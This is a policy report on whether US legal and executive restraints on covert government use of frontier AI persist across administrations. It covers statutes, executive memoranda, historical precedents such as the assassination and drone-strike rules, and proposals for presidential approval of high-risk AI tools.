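# Constraining covert government use of frontier AI across changes of administration

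## What covert use of frontier AI is and what a new president can change

Covert use of frontier AI is a government's use of one of the most capable AI models in an operation whose sponsor or existence it intends to hide. A restraint is any limit on such use, whether adopted by the executive itself or imposed by others, such as a legislature or the company that supplies the model. Presidents leave after four or eight years, but the agencies and many of their secret operations continue. The question is whether a restraint that one president accepted still constrains the next.

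Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where Congress and the press have forced the most disclosure. When President Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to overthrow Iran's elected government in 1953, no statute required him to tell Congress (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). Press disclosures in the 1970s led to a first law on covert action in 1974, then to two congressional investigations and permanent intelligence committees in both chambers. Reports from these investigations and committees, along with later scandals, make it possible to trace a restraint through several presidencies.

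Few other countries have a record comparable to the American one. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* had to rely on leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and public statements in trying to establish how British agencies use AI. The American record is skewed, though, because it consists of operations that became public. A restraint leaves little trace if agencies quietly obeyed it or broke it without getting caught.

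### Covert action and clandestine operations

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI available at a given time. In April 2026 it included an unreleased Anthropic model that, by the company's account, had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that intelligence agencies and their suppliers were discussing how such a model would affect cyber missions. A model at the frontier on one inauguration day will probably look ordinary by the next, so a restraint that lists models by name will become outdated even if no one repeals it.

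Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, defines "covert action" as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes some activities, including intelligence collection and traditional military activities. No statute gives a general definition of a clandestine operation. DeVine uses the Defense Department's definition, which is based on concealing the operation itself, whether or not anyone would deny having sponsored it.

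Suppose an American agency sends an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, into the computers of a foreign port. If the agent copies the cargo records and leaves, the operation is clandestine, because the agency wants nobody to know that anything happened. If the agent stops the cranes for a week to hurt the country's economy, the operation is covert action, because the agency is hiding its responsibility for a disruption that everybody can see.

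Stopping the cranes as a covert action requires a finding, the president's written determination that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. No agency may spend money on a covert action until the president has made a finding. Copying the records doesn't require one, although the agency may have to notify Congress. Yet the two operations share most of their steps, and an agent already inside the port's network could switch from one to the other with one more instruction.

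The statutory definition of covert action does not mention technology, so having a model run an operation neither makes it covert action nor exempts it from the rules. AI reduces the labour involved. According to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September 2026 that cyberattacks which once took hundreds of hours of manual work now take hours or minutes. He was describing hostile states, but the same reduction applies to American operators.

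### What the CIA has disclosed

The public record on the CIA's own use of AI consists largely of speeches. On 9 April 2026 Ellis disclosed that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ slightly on whether people were involved in producing that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes no human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report fully autonomous. Defense One's wording allows for some human involvement. None of the three identifies the report's subject.

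Much of the disclosed work sounds like office work, such as the data processing and translation projects mentioned in The Decoder. Ellis also described AI "coworkers" that will help analysts draft judgments and check them against the agency's standards. These will be built into every analytic platform within two years, according to Semafor. Ellis said that officers will manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

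The CIA's hacking arm, the Center for Cyber Intelligence, is the part of the agency that comes closest to covert action. Director John Ratcliffe made it a full mission center in October 2025, which gave its leaders direct access to him and priority for staff and resources. The agency informed Congress but made no immediate public announcement, and the change became widely known only in 2026, through The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division*. The Decoder reports that the center is also due to make greater use of AI, and describes it as overseeing the CIA's "covert" hacking. "Covert" is a journalist's word here and doesn't establish the hacking's legal status, since much of the center's known work is espionage, which is ordinarily clandestine collection.

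Later speeches used stronger language but added little detail. On 30 June 2026 Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, called the cyber centre a "sword" and said it would not be misplaced to describe frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". On 8 September Ellis credited the centre with the intelligence that let American forces find and seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and said that AI gives cyber operations otherwise unimaginable speed and scale. CyberScoop's *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* notes that he gave no details of the Maduro operation's methods, systems or sources. Whether AI played any part in it remains unknown.

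None of these statements establishes that the CIA has used a frontier model in a covert action. A paper from the Aspen Institute (2024) comes closest. It lists covert action among the CIA's missions and adds that AI plays a growing role in all of them, but it gives no example. The speakers also had reasons to sound bold, since they were addressing technology companies whose products and engineers the agency wants. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists, because covert action is by definition action the government does not intend to acknowledge. Whoever drafts a restraint therefore has to do it without knowing what the agencies already do.

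### Who can undo a restraint

A restraint can take several legal forms, and they differ most in whose consent it takes to remove them.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Congress, by passing another law; no president can do it alone |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president, or the same one, alone |
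| National security memorandum | The president, sometimes in secret | Any later president, or the same one, alone |
| Agency directive | The head of an agency, or the Director of National Intelligence for all the intelligence agencies | The same official, a successor, or the president by instruction |
| Contract term | An agency and its supplier | The two together; the agency can also take its business elsewhere |

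A statute is the only form in the table that a president cannot withdraw or sidestep by choosing another supplier. It also limits which operations the president can approve, because under the U.S. Code a finding may not authorise anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. Intelligence agencies also may not spend funds on an activity for which Congress has denied funding. A new president with friendly majorities in both chambers can still get a statute changed, but only through votes that leave a record.

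Orders, memoranda and directives are executive instruments, which a president or an agency can issue and withdraw without Congress. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that executive orders and presidential directives both stay in force after a change of administration until a president acts again, unless the document itself provides otherwise. Other departments treat the office's advice as binding. An incoming president who does nothing therefore keeps the predecessor's restraints, including the 2026 memorandum on national security AI.

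The same opinion shows that a president can end them with little formality. The office held that the effect of a presidential decision depends on its substance rather than its title, and it cited 1945 advice that a letter from President Roosevelt had the force of law. If so, an unpublished directive should be able to override a published order, though the opinion does not discuss that case. In principle, the public could go on reading an order that is no longer in effect.

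Agency directives rank lower still, and they can give the agencies they bind a lot of discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that Intelligence Community Directive 112, on notifying Congress of activities other than covert action, lets each agency determine which of its activities are reportable. A new president can appoint agency heads who will read such a directive differently, or rewrite it.

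Contract terms are an appealing constraint because the company does not change at an election, but their strength depends on how much the government needs that company. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the move in court. Ellis did not name Anthropic in his April speech, but Defense One reported that he warned against letting "the whims of a single company" decide what his officers may do with the technology. He added that the agency was looking to use several vendors.

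### Four ways a restraint fails

The table covers only reversals, in which a later administration openly replaces or withdraws a restraint. Because reversals are visible, opponents can object and foreign governments can adjust. A restraint can also stop working without any change to its text.

One way is for officials to reinterpret the text, often in secret. In 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the federal ban on torture covered only the most extreme suffering. Congress had not changed the law, and the public did not see the opinion until 2004. Nineteen former lawyers of the office later drew up ten principles for its conduct, which a paper from the American Constitution Society (2007) recommended as a reference point for reform. A restraint on AI would also leave much room for reinterpretation. A rule that a human must approve each operation, for instance, means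 little if "operation" can cover a campaign of ten thousand intrusions.

In a concealed breach, officials knowingly break a rule and hide the fact, rather than reinterpreting the rule. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration diverted money from arms sales to Iran to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua, and did not inform Congress, although it already had a duty to do so. DeVine counts the affair among the episodes that led Congress to tighten its reporting rules in 1991.

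The last way is to move the activity to an office or legal category that the restraint does not cover. For example, the military can conduct activities that set the conditions for a possible later mission, called operational preparation of the environment, without a finding. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the Defense Department applied this label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation" might one day exist, so that secret intelligence work often escaped the committee's scrutiny. The committee made much the same complaint in 2016, which suggests that the first had little effect. DeVine reproduces both passages. Something similar could happen with AI. A former CIA official told The Record that if the government really means to use cyber operations as a deterrent, the job will go to the Pentagon. A restraint written only for the CIA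 would then constrain very little, even though it remained in force.

A stronger legal form mainly protects against reversal. A statute is much harder to withdraw than an order, but government lawyers can misread it just as easily, and officials can break it or work around it. A president who cannot get a law repealed may even have more reason to evade it secretly. The hidden failures can happen without a change of president, as they did in each of the cases above. But a new president brings in new lawyers and agency heads all at once, and few of them will have a stake in their predecessors' promises.

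The underlying difficulty is that a state's intentions can change, either because different people take over the decisions or because the same people come to want something else. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, calls this the type shift problem. After such a change, a president's promise may be a poor guide to what the state will do next, even if it was sincere when made and other governments were right to believe it.

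## Deciding which uses of AI a restraint has to cover

Whoever writes a restraint has to say which activities it covers. Existing legal categories, such as covert action, are an unreliable way to do this because they depend mostly on who runs an operation and on its stated purpose. A new administration can change both while the AI goes on doing the same thing.

The category also determines whom the government has to tell, and when. As DeVine explains, Title 50 of the U.S. Code governs intelligence activities, with an emphasis on notifying the congressional intelligence committees before each one begins. Title 10 governs military operations, and the Defense Department generally tells the armed services committees about secret ones only after they have begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign. The president must personally approve a covert action, but the defence secretary can authorise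 many clandestine military operations alone.

### What the law leaves out of covert action

Section 3093 of the U.S. Code takes four groups of activity out of the definition of covert action:

- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence, operational security and administrative work;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support to them;
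- traditional law enforcement by American law enforcement agencies, and routine support to it;
- routine support to the overt activities of other American agencies abroad.

The section does not define "primary", "traditional" or "routine", although much depends on their meaning. If an AI agent can both copy a port's records and stop its cranes, the agency running it is the first to decide which purpose is primary.

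An operation that uses a frontier model can probably still count as a "traditional military activity", because the conditions DeVine describes don't concern the tools used. The activity must take place under a military chain of command, as part of a current or anticipated conflict in which the United States publicly acknowledges its overall role.

The term "routine" is harder to apply. A planning model that staff officers use every day is presumably routine support to their operations. A model that the CIA trains for one military strike may not be, and DeVine classes support that is more than routine as covert action. As agencies use AI for more of their work, more of its uses will look routine.

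### Military cyber operations

Before 2018, officials disagreed about whether secret military hacking counted as a traditional military activity. As a result, according to the U.S. Congress' *Affirming the authority of the Secretary of Defense to conduct military activities* (2018), the Defense Department could propose only operations outside active war zones that it could conduct overtly, from computers traceable to the United States. The legislators who settled the final text of that year's defence act thought this was far too narrow and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" deliberating.

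Under section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, a clandestine military cyber operation now counts as a traditional military activity, so it is not covert action and needs no presidential finding. Congress defined these operations as ones meant not to be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", the same words that section 3093 of Title 50 uses for covert action.

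To qualify, a military operation must also have one of three purposes: defending against or deterring attacks, supporting "information related capabilities" (which may include deception and psychological operations), or forming part of an approved military plan "in anticipation of hostilities or as directed by the President or the Secretary". Read broadly, the last few words would cover nearly any hacking the defence secretary orders.

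The same legislators wrote that they did not expect the department to conduct clandestine cyber attacks routinely, especially outside hostilities. They put this expectation in their explanation, not in the statute, so a later secretary could ignore it without breaking the law. The statute does require a quarterly briefing to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

Under section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the secretary of defence must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" cyber operation. Such an operation is intended to cause a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation, or on a country with which American forces are not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also either rate medium or high on at least one listed risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection,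 or be one the secretary chooses to report anyway. The retaliation estimate comes from the operation's own planning documents. Section 396 sets the same deadline whenever the military uses an approved cyber capability as a weapon, regardless of risk. Both sections exempt covert action, which the intelligence committees oversee.

In *The Bloody Nose*, Ali (2019) argued that section 395 would not change the oversight of preparatory cyber operations. Congress rewrote the section's definition in 2021, but the argument probably still holds, because an AI agent that only secures access for later use may not yet be intended to achieve any "cyber effect".

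### Special access programs

A special access programme is a classified defence programme with tighter access and narrower reporting than other classified programmes. It can contain a weapon, a hacking tool or a planning system, because the label describes only how the US Defense Department guards the programme. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, bars the department from starting one until it has notified the congressional defence committees and waited 30 days. The section also requires yearly reports on each programme's cost and milestones, and a justification for every new one.

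A program is "waived" when the secretary decides that including certain information in these reports would harm national security. That information then goes only to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee, at most twelve people if the appropriations subcommittees are counted separately. The waiver does not remove the 30-day wait.

The yearly reports may have lapsed. A note to section 119 in the U.S. Code refers to a 2016 law that set them to end on 31 December 2021, although the text requiring them was still in place in August 2026. A restraint that depends on these reports should require them again.

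The department has another secrecy label, "alternative compensatory control measures", which the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* regulates in much the same way as special access programs. The main difference is that the secretary can start such a programme immediately if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave damage", and tell the committees within ten days. Relabelling a special access program this way would therefore give the secretary an emergency exception. Moving a programme out of the Defense Department may achieve less, because the U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* extends to similar programmes anywhere in the federal government, including those the president sets up.

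### The ban on influencing Americans

Section 3093 contains one flat prohibition, on covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". No president can waive it, because a finding cannot authorise a breach of statute. But the ban applies only to covert action, and only where the influence is intended.

In 2019 Congress also classed clandestine military operations in the "information environment" as traditional military activities, in a law that appears as a note to the U.S. Code section *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. Lawfare described this as the same approach Congress had taken to cyber operations. The classification put these operations outside the section 3093 ban. Congress did not add a military counterpart until December 2022. That provision, section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, forbids spending defence funds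 on clandestine influence operations designed to sway American politics, opinion, policy or media. Other rules may have applied in the meantime, but the three-year gap shows the risk of attaching a restraint to a single legal category.

Neither ban covers accidental influence. A model can write thousands of posts a day for a foreign audience, and some Americans will read them. The department's information operations adviser does have to run a process for reducing that risk.

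### Five uses and their labels

Whether a restraint covers a use of AI depends heavily on how that use is labeled, as the following hypothetical examples show. In each, the operators use a frontier model and hide what they are doing.

| Use | Category that fits best | Who must be told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run false personas abroad | Covert action if the CIA runs them; traditional military activity if the military does | CIA: intelligence committees, normally beforehand. Military: defence committees, within 48 hours after a new plan begins |
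| AI agent sabotaging a foreign data centre | The same split | CIA: as above. Military: defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards if the operation is "sensitive" or uses an approved cyber weapon, otherwise quarterly |
| Weapon designed by AI | No operational category during development; possibly a special access program | Defence committees, 30 days before a special access program starts |
| AI analysis of purchased data on citizens | Intelligence collection or law enforcement | Intelligence committees, if an intelligence agency judges the activity significant enough to report |
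| AI planning of a raid | Support to a traditional military activity | Defence committees, within 48 hours after a raid to kill, capture or free particular people |

Moving the false-persona work from the CIA to a military command removes the requirements for a finding and advance notice, even if the accounts and their posts stay the same. The military notice must still describe the target audience and the techniques, so the defence committees should learn that AI is writing the posts. A change in a plan's scope triggers a new notice, but going from a hundred accounts to a million might not count as a change in scope. If the personas only drew information out of people, an agency could call the work intelligence collection.

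Section 395 less clearly covers the data-centre sabotage. It applies to effects on a "country", and a military lawyer might argue that a private company's data centre is not one. If the lawyer prevailed and the agent was not an approved cyber weapon, the defence committees would hear about the attack only at the quarterly briefing. Treating the sabotage as covert action would mean earlier notice, but to the intelligence committees, or to as few as eight congressional leaders if the president limited access.

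The covert action rules do not yet apply to the AI-designed weapon, because designing something does not influence conditions abroad. The department decides whether to make the project a special access program. If it doesn't, the 30-day wait does not apply and the design work can continue under ordinary classification. If the CIA developed the weapon under an existing finding, it might have to notify the intelligence committees, because section 3093 lists expanded authority for research and development among the factors for judging whether a new undertaking is significant.

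The analysis of citizens' data may affect Americans most directly, yet it is the use furthest from the law on covert action, and none of the 48-hour rules applies to it. In 2023 Congress told the Defense Department to apply AI to data about foreign cyberspace and to brief the defence and intelligence committees twice a year. Congress specified that the provision gave the department no new authority to acquire commercially available data. The provision neither permits nor forbids analysing purchased records on Americans. If the government relabelled this work as law enforcement rather than intelligence, even the discretionary notice to the intelligence committees might end.

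The law covers the raid but not its planning. Section 130f of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees afterwards, but not to disclose that a model chose the route or the target. The secretary must also brief the committees periodically on the personnel and equipment assigned to such operations, but a planning model might not count as equipment. If the CIA ran the same raid as a covert action, the president would have to sign a finding first. President Carter did not tell Congress in advance about the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and section 130f would not require advance notice of a military rescue today.

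### A presidential determination for risky AI

One way to avoid relying on the labels is to regulate the AI itself. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Ashley Deeks (2023), a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, proposed that the president sign an "AI Determination" before any agency uses a high-risk AI tool. She modelled the idea on the covert action statute. She wanted the president to be personally accountable for such tools, and expected that drafting a determination would prompt officials and lawyers from several agencies to argue over each tool first.

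Her trigger applies if a tool poses a significant risk of loss of life, or if its unauthorised disclosure would carry a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to America's diplomatic or military relations. Much of the wording matches the factors that section 3093 already lists for judging whether a new undertaking under an existing finding is significant.

The determination would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The president would also conclude in it that the use is necessary for national security, breaks no law and brings benefits that outweigh the risks. Congressional committees would learn of the determination soon after it is signed, and the executive would then have to keep them informed of significant failures and changes. The committees might therefore receive notice after the first use, which is later than the covert action statute normally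 allows.

Deeks also suggested a stricter ban on domestic influence that would cover any use of high-risk AI highly likely to influence American politics or opinion, even unintentionally. The false personas would be much harder to run under this rule, particularly in English.

Her trigger clearly covers the data-centre sabotage, since disclosure could badly damage relations with the target country. It covers the false personas if they target a friendly country, but perhaps not if relations are already hostile. The raid involves an obvious risk of death, though an agency could argue that the soldiers, not the planning model, create this risk. Because the president would approve a tool rather than an operation, a single determination could cover many later raids, including those ordered by a successor, unless the statute made it expire.

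It is unclear what counts as the "tool" in the case of the AI-designed weapon, because the design model may never leave the laboratory and the finished weapon may contain no AI. In their work on reassuring rivals, Patell and Guest point out that technologies that come out of AI research could be used to threaten other countries without any further help from the AI. A trigger would therefore have to mention the products of AI as well as AI systems.

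The trigger probably doesn't cover the purchased data at all, because searching Americans' records seldom risks lives or foreign relations. Deeks's list of high-risk tools includes those that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, but her shorter trigger doesn't obviously cover them. A drafter could fix this by adding a third part to the trigger that covers serious harm to the rights of people in the United States.

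Deeks aimed her proposal at uses "not otherwise covered by existing reporting statutes". If a law copied that phrase, it could exempt the military versions of the personas, the sabotage and the raid, because Congress already gets notice of them afterwards. Agencies would then keep their incentive to relabel operations. It would be safer to exempt only operations for which the president has already signed a finding that describes the AI.

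### Tools, effects and the cost of asking

Deeks's trigger combines two approaches that a drafter could also use separately. A trigger based only on the tool would apply whenever an agency used a model above some capability level, for any purpose. One based only on the effect would apply to any operation that risked deaths or a diplomatic crisis, with or without AI.

The tool-based version would cover all five hypothetical uses, at least while the frontier model was running, and an agency could not avoid it by describing its purpose differently. But it would also cover routine uses such as translating a newspaper. It would need constant updating, and an agency might get around it by using a slightly weaker model or a weapon that a frontier model had already designed. An effect-based trigger needs less updating and covers such a weapon more easily, but someone has to estimate the effects in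 advance, and that will usually be the agency that wants to go ahead.

A high threshold could keep either trigger from being too broad. Without one, a tool-based rule could require the president to make too many determinations, because the CIA plans to put AI into all its analytic platforms. An effect-based rule might do the same, since almost any secret operation would embarrass the government if it leaked. Section 3093 has listed similar risks since 2010, qualified by words like "significant" and "serious", and covert action has continued. Deeks also noted that Congress could lengthen or shorten the list of tools covered.

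More evidence supports the objection that approval would be too slow. Congress passed the 2018 cyber law in response to years of deliberation within the executive branch, and AI agents shorten the time officials have to approve an operation. As a fallback, Deeks suggested that Cabinet-level officials sign instead of the president. Approving a tool once, before any emergency, would also avoid a delay at the moment of use, but it would weaken control, because an official who approves a hacking agent cannot know whose computers it will enter months later.

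An effect-based trigger limited to operations that use AI or its products seems the better choice, provided that it applies to every agency and includes harm to people at home. A new administration's lawyers could weaken it by deciding that a risk is no longer "serious". Congress could leave them less room to do so by listing some uses that always count, such as letting an AI agent damage computers in a country with which the United States is not at war.

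## Relying on a president's own order

A president can act alone to adopt any of these triggers by signing an order. Presidents have used orders to limit secret operations and new weapons since at least 1969. Five cases are documented well enough to trace into later administrations, though that is a small sample.

| Restraint | Date and form | What later presidents did | Breach that came to light |
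|---|---|---|---|
| No biological weapons or toxins | Nixon, November 1969 and February 1970; public statements backed by memoranda | Ford ratified a treaty ban in 1975; George H. W. Bush signed a criminal law in 1990 | Yes: the CIA still had a lethal toxin in 1975 |
| No assassination | Ford, February 1976; executive order | Carter and Reagan reissued it in broader words; later administrations narrowed its meaning | None acknowledged |
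| Approval rules for offensive cyber operations | Obama, October 2012; secret directive | Trump replaced it in 2018; Biden reportedly kept most of the replacement | None known |
| Limits on drone strikes outside war zones | Obama, May 2013; policy guidance | Trump loosened them in 2017, Biden tightened them in 2022, Trump loosened them again in 2025 | Disputed: a 2013 strike in Yemen |
| No cyberattack on Iraqi banks | George W. Bush's administration, 2003; a decision about one plan | They inherited no rule; Trump reportedly let the CIA attack banks from 2018 | No rule to breach |

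### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine its research to defence. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. The Army destroyed its stocks, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, in a storeroom in Washington.

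The CIA found the toxin in 1975, while the Senate's Church Committee was investigating American intelligence. The chemist who had kept it told the committee that he thought Nixon's order applied to the Defense Department. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of the agency's toxins, but nobody could produce a written instruction. Nothing suggests that Nixon knew the CIA still had the toxin. Even when a president sincerely intends a restraint, officials a few levels down may not carry it out.

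Nixon's successors nevertheless made the ban much stronger. President Ford ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, and Congress later made it a crime to develop or possess such weapons. Apart from a ban on abusive interrogation, Congress has put few other presidential restraints on secret activity into statute. It probably helped that Nixon's advisers doubted the military value of germ weapons for a country with nuclear ones, so the government lost little by giving them up, whereas agencies want frontier AI far more.

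The ban was also open to reinterpretation. Nixon's memorandum allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where defence required it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. Officials considered both projects defensive. A ban on offensive AI hacking would have the same weakness if it exempted defensive research, because a model that finds flaws in American networks can find them in foreign ones.

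### The assassination ban

The Church Committee also uncovered CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. It proposed a law against assassination, but Congress did not pass one. Instead, Ford's executive order of February 1976 barred government employees from taking part in "political assassination". President Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978 and extended the ban to anyone acting on the government's behalf. President Reagan kept the wider version in Executive Order 12333 of 1981, which no president has withdrawn.

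None of the three orders defines assassination. In a 1989 memorandum, an Army lawyer, W. Hays Parks, concluded that the ban did not cover killing enemy commanders in war, or terrorists in self-defence. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Clinton's lawyers used the self-defence argument to clear plans to kill Osama bin Laden. In 2010 the Justice Department applied similar reasoning in an opinion on Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom a drone killed the following year. The government released the opinion only in 2014, after a court fight. President Trump's officials also defended the 2020 killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani as self-defence.

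Some of this narrowing is reasonable. Ford was responding to plots against political leaders in peacetime, and few lawyers would call shooting an enemy commander in battle assassination. The ban may also have stopped the conduct that prompted it, since nobody has confirmed a later CIA plot to poison a foreign leader. Still, a reader in 1981 could hardly have predicted that the order would permit the planned killing of an American citizen far from any battlefield. The main limit is now how government lawyers define "self-defence" and "imminent threat", and those definitions can change without an amendment to the order.

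If an AI restraint barred "autonomous attacks" without defining them, officials who wanted to release a hacking agent could similarly call it a defensive response to earlier intrusions by the target country.

### Drone strikes

President Obama's May 2013 guidance on strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" required that the target pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The government published a summary immediately and the full text in 2016, after a lawsuit.

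Publishing a summary of Obama's rules let outsiders judge strikes against them. In December 2013 a drone hit a wedding convoy in Yemen and killed at least twelve people. Human Rights Watch concluded that some of them, possibly all, may have been civilians and questioned whether the strike had met the rules. American officials maintained that the dead were militants. In 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Obama had secretly exempted CIA strikes in Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement. If the report is right, the public summary was wrong about the policy in the country where the CIA had carried out most of its strikes.

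Trump loosened the rules in two ways in 2017. In the spring he classed parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from Obama's guidance without changing it. In October he replaced the guidance, dropping the imminent-threat requirement and letting commanders approve strikes under plans for whole countries. His rules appeared to keep the requirement of "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed, but a review by President Biden's officials found that in some places a lower standard had applied to adult men.

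Biden required White House approval for such strikes on his first day in office, then issued permanent rules in October 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had loosened the limits again, a few weeks into his second term.

### Offensive cyber operations

Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), from October 2012, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences, such as loss of life or serious harm to foreign relations. Several departments had to examine each proposal first. The directive was secret, and the public could read it only because Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked it in 2013.

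In August 2018, Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, the same month Congress settled that secret military hacking was a traditional military activity. The memorandum let him delegate authority for such operations to the defence secretary, with a shorter review by other departments. Members of the armed services committees struggled to see the text until a law of December 2019 required the White House to show it to them. Biden's staff reviewed the memorandum, but CyberScoop reported in 2022 that the Pentagon would keep most of the powers it had been given. No replacement by a later president has become public.

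A party that returns to the White House does not always restore its old rules. Biden brought back limits on drones close to Obama's, but not Obama's limits on hacking. By 2021 the Pentagon had built plans and habits around the looser cyber rules, and many officials believed those rules worked. Agencies that have spent a few years running operations with AI agents are likely to defend their freedom in the same way.

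An administration sometimes holds back from an operation without writing a rule against it. In 2009 the *New York Times* reported that American officials had planned a cyberattack before the 2003 invasion of Iraq to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and cripple the country's financial system. The Bush administration never approved the attack, because officials feared the damage would spread to banks in Europe and the United States. Their reasoning would have applied to many later operations, but no one was required to follow it. Yahoo News reported in 2020 that President Trump had signed a finding in 2018 that gave the CIA more freedom to run cyberattacks, including against banks. Both accounts depend on unnamed officials.

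### What Biden's AI memorandum prohibited

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election. The White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, as the memorandum's title begins, dealt mainly with national security systems, the computers that agencies use for intelligence, command and weapons. Most of the concrete limits were in an accompanying framework, which banned agencies from using AI to:

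- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or access to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer a person's emotional state, with narrow exceptions;
- infer traits such as religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight;
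- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove a human from steps critical to the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

Another list set out "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue only if they assessed the risks, tested the system and kept it under human oversight. One entry covered malicious software that would let AI rewrite code, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure without human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these precautions for a particular system, subject to yearly review.

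The framework was a weak restraint on covert action. It did not prohibit false personas abroad or the sabotage of a foreign port. A self-spreading sabotage agent would have needed tests and paperwork, unless the agency waived them. Two of the nine prohibitions covered only "unlawful" conduct, so they added little to existing law. The rules on tracking people and inferring their traits went further and would have limited what an agency could do with purchased data on Americans.

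Any stricter limits on covert use may have been secret. NSM-25 had a classified annex, which the White House said covered "additional sensitive national security issues", such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The public cannot know whether the annex restrained or authorised American operations.

Trump left NSM-25 formally in force for more than sixteen months after taking office, although his first AI order, in January 2025, had told officials to undo measures taken under Biden's AI policy. The CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report, disclosed in April 2026, probably dates from this period. Under the framework, a report based solely on AI output had to carry a warning. The agency has not disclosed whether this one did, so outsiders cannot check whether it complied, even though the rule was clear and the project is publicly acknowledged.

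### What Trump's memorandum changed

Trump signed the replacement on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework and its nine prohibitions.

The memorandum keeps several earlier principles in more general form. Agencies must test their AI systems and be able to monitor and correct them. Their use of AI must be consistent with the Constitution and privacy law, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for it. The memorandum also bars using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

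The largest additions concern suppliers. Agencies must make sure no company can disable or alter a model that military operations depend on without the government's approval, and they must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy. The memorandum also orders faster access to frontier models from several companies and a yearly review of agency guidance. Frequent review suits a fast-moving technology, but it gives officials a regular chance to loosen limits that have become inconvenient.

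The memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance adds little protection, because agencies already had to obey the law. Banning "unauthorized" surveillance also adds little if the officials who want the surveillance can authorize it. A standard closing clause states that the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

The White House defended the change in its *Fact Sheet*, calling NSM-25 outdated and arguing that it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them too dependent on single suppliers. The White House also called civil liberties "non-negotiable".

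The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the change replaced a framework of concrete steps for protecting rights with only general commitments. EPIC also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when many of the same protections cover noncitizens in the United States.

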